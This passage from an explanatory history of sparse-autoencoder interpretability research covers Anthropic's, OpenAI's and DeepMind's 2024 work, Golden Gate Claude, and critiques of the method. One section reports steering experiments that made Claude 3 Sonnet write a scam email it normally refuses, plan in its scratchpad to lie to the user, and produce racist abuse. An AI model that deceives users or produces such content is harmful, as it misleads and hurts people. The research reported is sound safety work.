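Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. The best number of latents, $F$, and the best number of training steps, $T$, also followed power laws in compute, $C$. Since $FT$ is proportional to $C$, the two exponents must add up to 1. In the team's experiments, the best $F$ grew somewhat faster than the best $T$, so a budget 100 times larger would be best spent on more than ten times as many latents and fewer than ten times as many steps.

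Anthropic used these results to decide how long to train its largest SAE and to narrow down the learning rate. It could now estimate the loss of a large run before paying for it. That made SAEs attractive to companies with a lot of computing power, because they could lower the loss by methods they already knew. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, called scaling the AI labs' "one weird trick". OpenAI followed in June with its SAE for GPT-4.

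Templeton and colleagues found that SAEs with a lower loss tended to have more interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that this loss was the best thing to minimize. They had fixed the weight of the L1 penalty at 5, and thought a loss with a different weight might have been a better guide. The curves predict the loss, but nobody had a similar curve for how much of Sonnet people could understand.

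### Bridges, bugs and basketball

The best-known latent in the largest SAE responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones include similar bridges and other tourist attractions. When the team gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, this latent had the highest average activation each time. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. A latent that merely matched strings of characters could not do this, so Sonnet must represent the name and the picture in similar ways.

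In the one-layer model, latents had mostly tracked particular tokens and their immediate context. Some of Sonnet's latents were much more abstract. One fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It also fired on division by zero. When the team set this latent to a high value, Sonnet produced an error message for code that had no bug. When they set it to a large negative value, Sonnet predicted what faulty code would have printed if it had been correct.

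Another latent fired on the names of functions that add numbers. It also fired on the names of functions that called an addition function, but not on those that called a multiplication function. Turning the latent on in code unrelated to addition made Sonnet respond as if the code added numbers.

These latents were harder to check than the Arabic one, because text about a bridge can't be identified by its character codes. The team therefore had Claude 3 Opus, a more powerful model, rate how well passages matched each latent's description. For each of four latents, it rated about 1,000 passages on which the latent was active. The passages with strong activations all matched the descriptions well, while weak activations were less specific.

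The team had picked those four latents because their meanings were simple. For a more representative sample, they had Opus score 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, using the same method as for the one-layer model. On average, the latents were significantly more interpretable than the neurons. The latents also weren't just copies of neurons. For 82% of those tested in the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3.

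Opus's ratings measure specificity, or whether the concept is present when the latent fires. Someone who wants to monitor a model also needs sensitivity, meaning that the latent fires whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to measure, and the Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check. One reader on the Alignment Forum looked up a latent for AI that threatens humanity and found closely related text among its weakest activations, which makes it hard to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. Robert AIZI (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, praised the work on a production model but worried about naming latents after their strongest examples.

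Researchers could also use the latents to find intermediate steps in Sonnet's reasoning. They gave it the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", then switched off each active latent and measured how much this lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the question was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the latents for California and Los Angeles had little effect, as expected.

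Someone reading a list of the most active latents could easily have missed this, because the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active. Across two examples, a latent's effect on the answer had a correlation of 0.12 with its activation and 0.81 with a gradient-based estimate similar to the one in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The team described the basketball question as somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the same method showed no interesting intermediate steps.

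### What was missing

Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest SAE. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. Roughly, an SAE with N live latents had an even chance of having a latent for a concept that appeared once in N tokens. The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live latents.

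This is a serious problem for enumerative safety, because the rarest concepts would be the last to appear. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list of features. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer with the methods of the time would take much more compute than training Sonnet, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

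An SAE can retain information about a concept without having a dedicated latent for it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but someone searching for a New York City latent would not find one.

The paper's other limitations ranged from easily fixed to fundamental. The team had trained the SAEs on ordinary text without any chatbot conversations, even though they wanted to understand a chatbot. The L1 penalty still caused shrinkage, which they believed did significant harm. They had no independent way to tell whether an SAE was good, and wrote that it was "unclear that they're really getting at the fundamental thing we care about". Even a complete list of features would not explain how the model uses them.

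### Latents for deception and dangerous content

Templeton and colleagues also searched for latents that might matter for safety. They found some that responded to biological weapons, scam emails, backdoors in code, racist slurs, flattery, secrecy, and people who bide their time while hiding their strength.

Changing these latents changed Sonnet's output to match. Sonnet normally refuses to write scam emails, but it wrote one when the team raised the value of the scam latent. When the team set the secrecy latent to five times its highest natural value, Sonnet wrote a plan to lie to the user in its scratchpad. With a latent for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum, Sonnet alternated between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it, which the team found unnerving.

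In one case, the team used latents to correct a false statement. When a user asks Sonnet to forget a word, its usual response is that it has done so, which is impossible for a transformer. Increasing the activation of a latent for inner conflict produced a response that included the word and stated that Sonnet could not forget it. Increasing the activation of a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate response.

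Templeton and colleagues warned repeatedly against reading too much into these latents. Sonnet had learned from text full of betrayal, flattery and killer robots, so it is unsurprising that it had latents for them. They thought it was more useful to ask when the latents become active. They also said that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

"Scaling Monosemanticity" was also cautious about interpreting the latents that responded when a user asked Sonnet about itself, which included latents for robots, ghosts, emotions and consciousness. A latent for emotions might be active simply because the model is about to write that it has no emotions.

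### Golden Gate Claude

Two days after the paper came out, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Sonnet with the bridge latent turned up. TestingCatalog's *Golden Gate Claude* dates the release to 23 May 2024. Users could start a conversation by clicking a small bridge icon on Anthropic's website. The model stayed online for 24 hours.

The team made the same kind of edit to Sonnet that Cunningham and colleagues had made to Pythia. They set one latent to a chosen value and left the rest of the activation alone, including the part the SAE had failed to reconstruct. They did this at every token, whether or not the text related to bridges. In the paper's example, they set the latent to ten times its highest natural value, and Sonnet replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

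Anthropic's post *Golden Gate Claude* explains that this differs from instructing a model to pretend to be a bridge, because the user's text does not change. The company also did not fine-tune the model on text about bridges. When a user asked how to spend \$10, Golden Gate Claude suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

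In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) called the model "absurdly fun and weird". When he asked it for pet pelican names, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". The recipe it gave him for chocolate-covered pretzels called for bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater, and included wiping away any fog before pouring on the chocolate. A note under the reply warned users not to expect reasonable responses.

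Golden Gate Claude reached people who would never have read the paper. Anyone could see that the bridge kept coming up and could test this by asking their own question, whereas assessing a claim about explained variance requires knowing what it measures and what a good score would be. The replies were also funny and short enough to share. Mowshowitz collected posts from people who wanted access, loved the result, or wanted a slider that would make a chatbot keep bringing up other subjects. Anthropic wrote that it wanted people to see the impact its interpretability work could have.

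The demonstration was good evidence that the latent's direction affects what Sonnet writes about bridges, but weak evidence about SAEs in general. The method leaves the SAE's error in place, so the steered model works even if the SAE has missed a third of what is in the activation. The team usually had to push latents beyond their natural range to get interesting results, and at around 100 times their maximum, the model typically produced nonsense. One user complained that Golden Gate Claude misread questions and changed the subject.

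Steering was also older than SAEs. Researchers had already changed models' behaviour with directions they found by other means, such as comparing activations on two sets of examples. Neel Nanda thought much of the hype came from people to whom steering itself was new. He gave Anthropic credit for steering the largest model he had seen steered, and for some imaginative choices of latents, but called this a difference of degree.

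### In the press

The paper received far more press attention than interpretability research usually does. The New York Times, Wired and TIME all covered it within days. Perrigo (2024) opened the TIME article, *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*, by saying that nobody can be sure a system is safe without knowing how it works, a problem readers could grasp without any background. He quoted Chris Olah, who led the research, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but no outside researchers. Amodei compared the work to an X-ray or MRI scan of a model, and Anthropic's information sheet for non-specialists also compared it to brain scans.

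Olah told Perrigo that interpretability had long been "on its own island", with only a hope of someday connecting to AI safety, and that he thought this was no longer true. "Scaling Monosemanticity" was more cautious, stating that it had not shown that any latent was useful for safety. Perrigo reported that caution and the cost of finding every feature.

Levy's *AI Is a Black Box* (Wired, 2024) told the story through Olah, who had spent a decade at Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic trying to find out what happens inside neural networks. VentureBeat published *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* before the public could try that version of the chatbot.

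Kevin Roose's article in The New York Times included an outside view from Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, who saw the work as a hopeful sign that large-scale interpretability might be possible. He compared it to the basic knowledge of the body that has helped people cure diseases. But Andreas had reviewed only a summary of the research, so he was not assessing the experiments. The Deccan Herald in India and The Star in Malaysia reprinted the article as *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (2024).

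Roose reported roughly 10 million features, close to the number of live latents in the largest SAE, and Olah's estimate that the largest models probably contain billions. The timing may have helped the story, since two senior safety researchers had left OpenAI the week before, which Roose mentioned. The following week, his podcast with Casey Newton featured Josh Batson, who co-wrote the paper. The episode, the New York Times' *Google Eats Rocks, a Win for A.I. Interpretability and Safety Vibe Check* (2024), opened with Google's AI search advising people to eat rocks and introduced the research as a breakthrough.

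Most of this coverage included the main caveats. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), for instance, noted that the research was expensive and that researchers might need to catalogue each model's features separately. But most of the people quoted were from Anthropic, and nobody in the TIME or New York Times articles asked whether a simpler method could have done the same.

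### Casper's objection

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher who had long criticized the field for not producing useful tools, did ask that question. On 5 May, before the paper came out, he had published ten predictions about what it would do. On the day of its release, he scored them in *EIS XIII* (2024):

| Prediction | Casper's probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| People judge whether latents look meaningful | 99% | Yes |
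| Researchers change hand-picked latents and watch the output | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data covers | 25% | No |
| Fine-tune through the SAE and beat standard methods | 20% | No |
| Show that the SAE removes abilities its training data did not cover | 20% | No |
| Detect unusual inputs from the SAE's reconstruction error | 15% | No |
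| Train the model against disturbances to its latents | 10% | No |
| Find and fix a new bug that the SAE's training data does not cover | 5% | No |
| Make edits chosen in advance, not suggested by the latents | 5% | No |

Every achievement he had thought likely happened, and none of the others did. He praised the paper's "brilliant experiments and interesting insights" but said it fell short of his expectations. His scoring rule gives an achievement with probability $p$ a score of $1-p$ points if it happens and $-p$ points if it doesn't. The total is therefore the number of achievements minus the number he expected, or $3 - 3.74 = -0.74$.

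That score is not very damning, because if the seven less likely achievements were independent, Casper's own probabilities gave about a one in three chance that none of them would happen. His stronger criticism was that interpretability can help safety only if it beats other methods at practical tasks, and that Anthropic had again offered hand-picked demonstrations without testing whether it does. He thought *Sparse Feature Circuits* had done better, because it used SAEs on a realistic kind of problem.

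"Scaling Monosemanticity" included a small comparison, in an appendix, between steering with latents and a simpler method. For seven latents that had steered Sonnet successfully, the team also built a steering direction by taking the average activations on one or two examples with the concept and subtracting the average on one or two without it. These directions worked about as well as the latents for two of the seven concepts and failed for the other five, including secrecy and flattery. But the team had started from cases where the latents worked, and noted that simpler methods might do as well or better with more examples. Researchers ran fuller comparisons in 2025.

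Casper also accused Anthropic of overselling its work, and wondered whether its interpretability research was becoming "safety washing", which makes a company look safe without making its products safer. He pointed to two exaggerated claims made after the company's earlier research. In October 2023, someone had declared in a viral post that interpretability was solved and safe superintelligence was certain. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had also told Britain's House of Lords that "recent advancements" had resolved AI's black box problem.

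Nanda and others replied that the firm was to blame for its false statement, since Anthropic had never said anything like it. Casper agreed that Olah's team had been clear about how much work remained, but he maintained that headlines such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to the misunderstanding.

Other replies defended the paper's purpose. One commenter pointed out that independent researchers could run some of the missing comparisons, but could not train SAEs on a model like Sonnet. Mowshowitz thought it was unreasonable for Casper to ask whether the technique beat the alternatives when Anthropic had asked whether it worked at all. Anthropic had also published 1,000 random latents from each SAE, so readers could check that the good examples were not rare exceptions.

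John Pressman, whom Mowshowitz quoted with approval, argued that control was the wrong test. Someone who builds a steering direction from examples has to choose the concept first, and learns little about which concepts the model uses. An SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. This is a good argument for using SAEs to explore models, but it doesn't address Casper's point about safety, because a company that wants to stop a known behaviour has already chosen the concept.

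Mowshowitz also expected most of the missing achievements to happen within a year. A question on the prediction site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, was a slightly stricter test. For a "yes", researchers had to publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Sonnet. The question's creator invited anyone who believed this had happened to make the case, and resolved the question as "no" on 2 June.

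## Three laboratories and a shared measure of progress, 2024

Casper wanted researchers to test SAEs against other methods on practical tasks, but for most of 2024 they mainly compared SAEs with other SAEs, using scores that were much easier to compute. Google DeepMind and OpenAI began working on SAEs that year, and between April and December their researchers and collaborators published four new designs that reconstructed activations better than the standard SAE did with the same number of active latents.

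### The trade-off curve

Raising the L1 penalty makes an SAE sparser but its reconstructions worse, so it is hard to rank two SAEs when one is sparser and the other more accurate. Researchers instead compared methods by training a series of SAEs with each one, varying only the strength of the penalty, and plotting reconstruction quality against L0 to get a curve for each method. A method is a Pareto improvement over another if its reconstructions are more accurate at every L0, which also means it needs fewer active latents to reach a given accuracy.

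To measure reconstruction quality, some papers used explained variance, and others used loss recovered or the rise in the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. A computer can calculate all of these from a sample of text without anyone examining the latents. Judging whether latents are interpretable is much slower, as Adam Jermyn's 412 ratings for the one-layer model had shown.

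The curve made SAE research look like ordinary machine learning, in which researchers take a standard task, change one part of a method and try to beat the best published number. A new SAE design might need only a different activation function and loss. Researchers could describe the change in one equation and show the gain in one graph, which is enough for a short paper.

### Shrinkage and Gated SAEs

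The standard SAE had an obvious fault to fix, the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. As in the earlier example, each active latent ends up $\lambda/2$ below its true strength, and the penalty switches off any latent weaker than that. With $\lambda = 1$, every latent that stays active loses 0.5. The table compares this with a rule that switches off anything below 0.5 and leaves the rest alone:

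| True strength | With the L1 penalty | With a cut-off at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods leave two latents active. If the three directions are at right angles, the total squared error is 0.66 with the L1 penalty and 0.16 with the cut-off. An SAE that can set some latents to zero without shrinking the others should therefore have a better trade-off curve.

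Wright and Sharkey had suggested correcting the strengths after training. But the penalty might also have led the SAE to learn worse directions, which no rescaling can repair. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to prevent the damage during training instead. Their design, which came from Google DeepMind in April, splits the encoder's job in two:

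$$f(x) = \mathbb{1}\big[W_g(x-b_d)+b_g > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_m(x-b_d)+b_m\big)$$

The left-hand part is a gate, which gives 1 for each latent that should be active and 0 for the others. The right-hand part estimates the latents' strengths, and the SAE multiplies the two results latent by latent ($\odot$). The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pushes the strengths down. Each row of $W_m$ is a rescaled copy of the same row of $W_g$, so the design adds only two parameters per latent.

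A gate that is either 0 or 1 provides no useful gradient for training, so the team applied the sparsity penalty to the positive values that feed into the gate. They also added a loss term that penalizes errors when the decoder reconstructs the activation from those values alone. These changes increased the compute per training step by up to 50%, so the team gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair.

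The team tested gated SAEs on a one-layer model, on Pythia-2.8B, and on Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. Gated SAEs had a better trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered throughout, and often needed only half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. Their reconstructions also showed almost no shrinkage. Correcting the activation strengths in a standard SAE without changing its directions closed only a small part of the gap, so most of the gain came from learning better directions.

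It was less clear whether the latents had become easier to understand. Raters who did not know which design each latent came from judged 342 latents as interpretable, uninterpretable or maybe interpretable. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.06$). Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded only that the two kinds were comparably interpretable.

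### TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK

In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed the L1 penalty altogether. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the others to zero, an idea that Makhzani and Frey had published in 2013:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b_d)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

Researchers can set L0 directly by choosing $k$, instead of trying different penalties until they find a suitable one. TopK had a better curve than the standard SAE, and its lead grew with the size of the dictionary. It had about the same reconstruction error as Gated SAEs but did less damage to the language model's predictions. OpenAI's team also recalculated the best strengths for the latents that each SAE had chosen. Unlike TopK's strengths, the standard SAE's were too low on average, but here too, correcting them closed only part of the gap between the two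 designs.

The drawback of TopK is that every token gets the same number of active latents, even though some activations contain much more information than others. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, allowed the number to vary. Their JumpReLU SAE, which DeepMind published in July, gives each latent its own threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

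Suppose the encoder gives a raw value of 2 when a feature is present, and interference from other features produces a value of up to 0.3 when it is absent. An ordinary ReLU lets the 0.3 through. Lowering the encoder's bias by 0.3 would stop this, but would also reduce the 2 to 1.7. A threshold of 0.5 removes the interference and leaves the 2 unchanged.

This loss penalises L0 itself, which earlier work had avoided because L0 changes in whole steps. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked with the average loss over many inputs, which changes smoothly because a slight rise in a threshold switches off only the few activations just above it. They estimated the slope from the raw values in a narrow window around the threshold. Training then moves the threshold to the point where switching off a borderline activation adds as much error, on average, as it removes in penalty. In the example in the table,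 keeping a latent of strength $s$ avoids an error of $s^2$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so $\lambda = 0.25$ gives the cut-off of 0.5.

On Gemma 2 9B, a newer open model from Google, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs at every level of sparsity, and matched or slightly beat TopK. They also took less compute to train than either. Five people rated 405 latents and found the three designs about equally interpretable. The team called JumpReLU "a mild improvement" on existing methods.

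In December, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced another way to let the number of active latents vary. BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens. Suppose $k = 2$ and the batch has two tokens, one with raw values of 5, 4 and 3 and the other with 1, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first token and 1 and 0.2 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 1, which is still an average of two per token, but with the 3 in place of the 0.2. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, because a token's latents should not depend on which other tokens are in its batch.

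With BatchTopK, some tokens used one latent and others more than 80. It beat TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Compared with JumpReLU on Gemma, it reconstructed activations more accurately at all three sparsity levels, but preserved the model's predictions better only at the sparsest. Bart Bussmann, an independent researcher, and Patrick Leask, of Durham University, worked with Neel Nanda, who was by then at DeepMind, through the MATS programme. They presented the result at a workshop in a paper of about four pages. They did not test whether people could interpret the latents, but expected them to be about as readable as TopK's because the designs are similar.

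### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken five sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the latents were dead at the end of training, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. To reduce the number of dead latents, the team initialized each latent's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

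Like Anthropic, OpenAI fitted scaling laws to its SAEs. If $C$ is the compute spent on the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4, the share of variance that the SAE fails to explain is approximately

$$0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084}$$

With a ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute, the unexplained share is about 31%. With 100 times as much compute, it drops to about 24%. According to the formula, no amount of compute would lower it below 9%. Gao and colleagues had not expected a lower limit, and suggested that the activations might contain noise or some other structure that sparse directions don't capture.

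They were also wary of using this curve to plan SAEs. A lower loss is directly useful in a language model because users want its predictions, but an SAE's reconstruction is only a means of getting good latents, and a larger dictionary makes reconstruction easier even if its latents are no better. The team therefore also trained SAEs until they stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so ten times as many latents would need about 4.5 times as many tokens and about 45 times the compute. Larger language models also needed larger SAEs to reach the same error.

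Good reconstruction was not the goal, so Gao and colleagues proposed other ways to judge an SAE. One test used 61 sets of labelled text, each for a property that a good dictionary might be expected to contain, such as sentiment or the language of a passage. For each property, they looked for the single latent that predicted it best. This test takes little compute, but it assumes that researchers know which features a model should have.

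They also tested whether simple descriptions of latents were too broad. OpenAI's earlier scoring method could give a high score to the description "stop" for a unit that fires only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". They used a program that describes each latent as a set of short token patterns, then measured recall, the share of the latent's activations that the patterns predict, and precision, the share of predicted activations that are real. The patterns for one latent had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while those for another had 0.06 and 0.05. The program can describe only very simple patterns, so a low score might mean that the latent responds to something more abstract.

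The team also tested how widely each latent's effects spread by removing latents from GPT-2 Small one at a time and recording how the scores of possible next tokens changed over a short stretch of text. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of these scores, while removing one coordinate of the residual stream affected 60%.

Dictionaries with more latents generally did better on all these tests, but the best number of active latents, $k$, depended on the test. A higher $k$ made latents harder to describe with token patterns, but improved the other two measures until so many latents were active that they were no longer sparse.

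Bricken and colleagues had proposed, but not run, a test that replaces latents with the values their descriptions predict. OpenAI's token patterns also made possible a version of this test that needed less compute. In GPT-2 Small, the patterns preserved more of the model's performance than an account based only on pairs of neighbouring tokens. That is a weak baseline, but the test evaluated the explanations and the reconstruction together, which the trade-off curve does not.

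The GPT-4 dictionary was far from complete. Passing GPT-4's activations through it reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with a tenth of the compute. In its 6 June announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that many latents had no clear pattern or also fired on unrelated text, and estimated that a full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features.

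OpenAI released its training code, a set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, and a website where visitors could browse latents from GPT-2 Small and GPT-4. One of the GPT-4 latents responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Outsiders could look at the GPT-4 latents but not experiment on the model's activations. The programmer Simon Willison, who had tried Golden Gate Claude two weeks earlier, described the work as "a similar result" to Anthropic's. In *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, he also pointed out that two of the nine authors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left OpenAI within the past month. They had led the team that did the research.

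### Gemma Scope

Outside researchers could train SAEs for small models cheaply, as Joseph Bloom had done for GPT-2. Larger models were much harder, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had used private ones. On 31 July, DeepMind released a large collection of trained SAEs for models that anyone could download. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different levels of sparsity:

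| Model | Layers covered | Places in each layer | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | All 26 | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Gemma 2 9B | All 42 | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 of 46 | Residual stream | 131,000 |

Only some layers had SAEs of every size. The collection contained over 30 million latents, although many probably overlapped.

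Training the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders (SAEs) took more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the figure as about 15% of the training compute for Gemma 2 9B. The company also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, as much data as a million copies of English Wikipedia. Storing them was cheaper than running the models again for each new SAE, but few universities could have afforded either.

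With SAEs at every layer, outsiders could try to trace circuits through a modern model, as Marks and colleagues had done in Pythia-70M. They could also study feature splitting by comparing SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer. DeepMind trained most of the SAEs on base models, which have not been fine-tuned into chatbots. The team found that these SAEs damaged the predictions of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B only slightly more than SAEs trained on that version did, so researchers could use the collection to study chatbots too. People who did not write code could explore the latents on Neuronpedia, as Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* advertised.

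Lieberum and colleagues included a list of 25 open problems by Nanda. Some were about improving SAEs or tracing circuits, such as working out how Gemma 2 2B adds numbers. Others were about whether the whole approach was sound, including whether SAEs find the concepts a model really uses and whether they help with practical tasks compared with "fair baselines". DeepMind had made SAEs much easier to use, and also much easier for sceptics to test.

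### Goodfire

Investors had also become interested. In August 2024, the start-up Goodfire announced that it had raised \$7 million to build interpretability tools for developers. *Goodfire raises \$7M seed* (Deng, 2024) lists Lightspeed Venture Partners as the lead investor. Tom McGrath, one of the three founders, had started DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and the other two came from a recruiting software company. The founders told customers that the tools would help them debug models and change the models' behaviour with less retraining and less trial and error with prompts.

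On 25 September, Goodfire released a chat interface for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The company had trained an SAE on one layer of the model and used Claude to label the latents. The interface showed users which latents had most influenced a reply and let them turn these up or down, as Anthropic had done with the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude.

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that an SAE trained on conversations worked better for steering than one trained on web text, because many of the latents that shape a reply are active on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. Some latents reliably changed the model's behaviour, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Strengthening a behaviour usually took one latent, but suppressing it often took several.

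Goodfire kept the ordinary ReLU and L1 penalty, following Anthropic's April recipe, instead of using any of that year's new designs. It explained that newer SAEs did better on "some proxy metrics", but that TopK and JumpReLU seemed to produce latents that fired very often. It had not tested whether this was a problem in practice, and it wanted to release something quickly.

Goodfire raised another \$50 million in April 2025, and *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic among the investors. A later round brought in \$150 million and valued the company at \$1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Goodfire had retired the SAE demonstration by February 2026, so the later investments show confidence in interpretability as a business more than in that product.

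### What three laboratories signalled

Between late May and the end of July 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all published large SAE projects on their own models. SAEs probably looked like a safe research topic to students, because three prestigious employers were using the method, free SAEs were available for modern models, and DeepMind had published a list of projects to try. New designs could also lead to publications. OpenAI's paper, for example, appeared at ICLR 2025, the same conference as *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

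Funders could see that the method no longer depended on one company's interest. The GPT-4 and Claude results also removed the objection that SAEs might work only on toy models. These were sensible reasons to take the method more seriously, though nobody surveyed students or funders about their actual reasons.

The three laboratories influenced one another, so their shared interest in SAEs was weaker evidence that the method worked than independent interest would have been. Their researchers read one another's drafts and reused one another's training methods, and OpenAI's team thanked people from both Anthropic and DeepMind for discussions. All three found readable latents in large models, so that finding was replicated. But none had shown that SAEs were better than simpler methods at a task people cared about. Lieberum and colleagues called SAEs "still an immature technique".

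### A better curve without better latents

Before the new designs appeared, Anthropic had tried a different penalty, which produced a better curve but less readable latents. Anthropic traced the problem to latents that fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens, and could not get rid of them despite considerable effort.

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more of these very frequent latents than Gated SAEs. Such latents made up less than 0.06% of a JumpReLU SAE, but each was active on so many tokens that together they could still matter. DeepMind's team found that they tended to be less interpretable, and acknowledged that removing them might push JumpReLU's curve back towards that of Gated SAEs. If so, part of JumpReLU's measured improvement over Gated SAEs came from latents that were harder to understand.

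Raters found typical latents about equally readable in all the designs they compared, even though the curves had improved considerably. This can still count as progress, because a more accurate SAE with equally readable latents describes more of what is in the activations. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not know how well even the ratings measured an SAE's usefulness, and wrote that the science of evaluating SAEs was "still in its infancy".

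An SAE can reconstruct activations better and still learn worse features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a later experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with $k = 20$ but only 23.4% with $k = 50$, although allowing more active latents normally makes reconstruction easier. Pressure for sparsity can also make features worse, for example through feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate in some cases because a more specialised latent activates instead. In 2025, researchers used SAEs to build probes for specific properties and found that the designs with better curves did not make better probes.

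## Doubts voiced while interest grew, 2023 to early 2025

Many of the people who criticised SAEs in 2024 were also building them. Joseph Bloom, who trained the GPT-2 dictionaries, co-wrote a paper showing that latents often fail to fire where they should. He co-wrote another with Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, which showed that SAEs do not produce a single correct list of features.

Some critics asked how much of a model's activations SAEs fail to reconstruct. Others asked whether latents match the units the model uses, and still others doubted that a readable latent shows anything about what a model has learned. These are separate questions. For example, an SAE could reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still divide them in a way unrelated to the model's computations.

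### What the reconstruction leaves out

Bloom called his reconstruction scores pretty good, although the worst of his SAEs raised GPT-2 Small's loss by almost 0.3. A reader pointed out that 0.3 is roughly the difference in loss between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, which is about seven times as large. Bloom agreed that the scores were good only in comparison with earlier ones.

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee, a researcher at MIT, found a more puzzling problem with the same SAEs. For each activation, he measured how far the reconstruction was from the original and picked a random point at the same distance. He then compared how much each replacement changed the model's predictions. He used the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities $P$ of the possible next tokens before the replacement with the probabilities $Q$ after it:

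$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Such changes may not affect the loss, because it depends only on the probability given to the token that actually comes next. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the replacement changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the loss stays the same, but the divergence is about 0.42.

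Across 2 million tokens, residual stream reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. Shrinkage did not explain the gap. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they suggested that SAEs make systematic mistakes and that reducing the reconstruction error might not make them more faithful.

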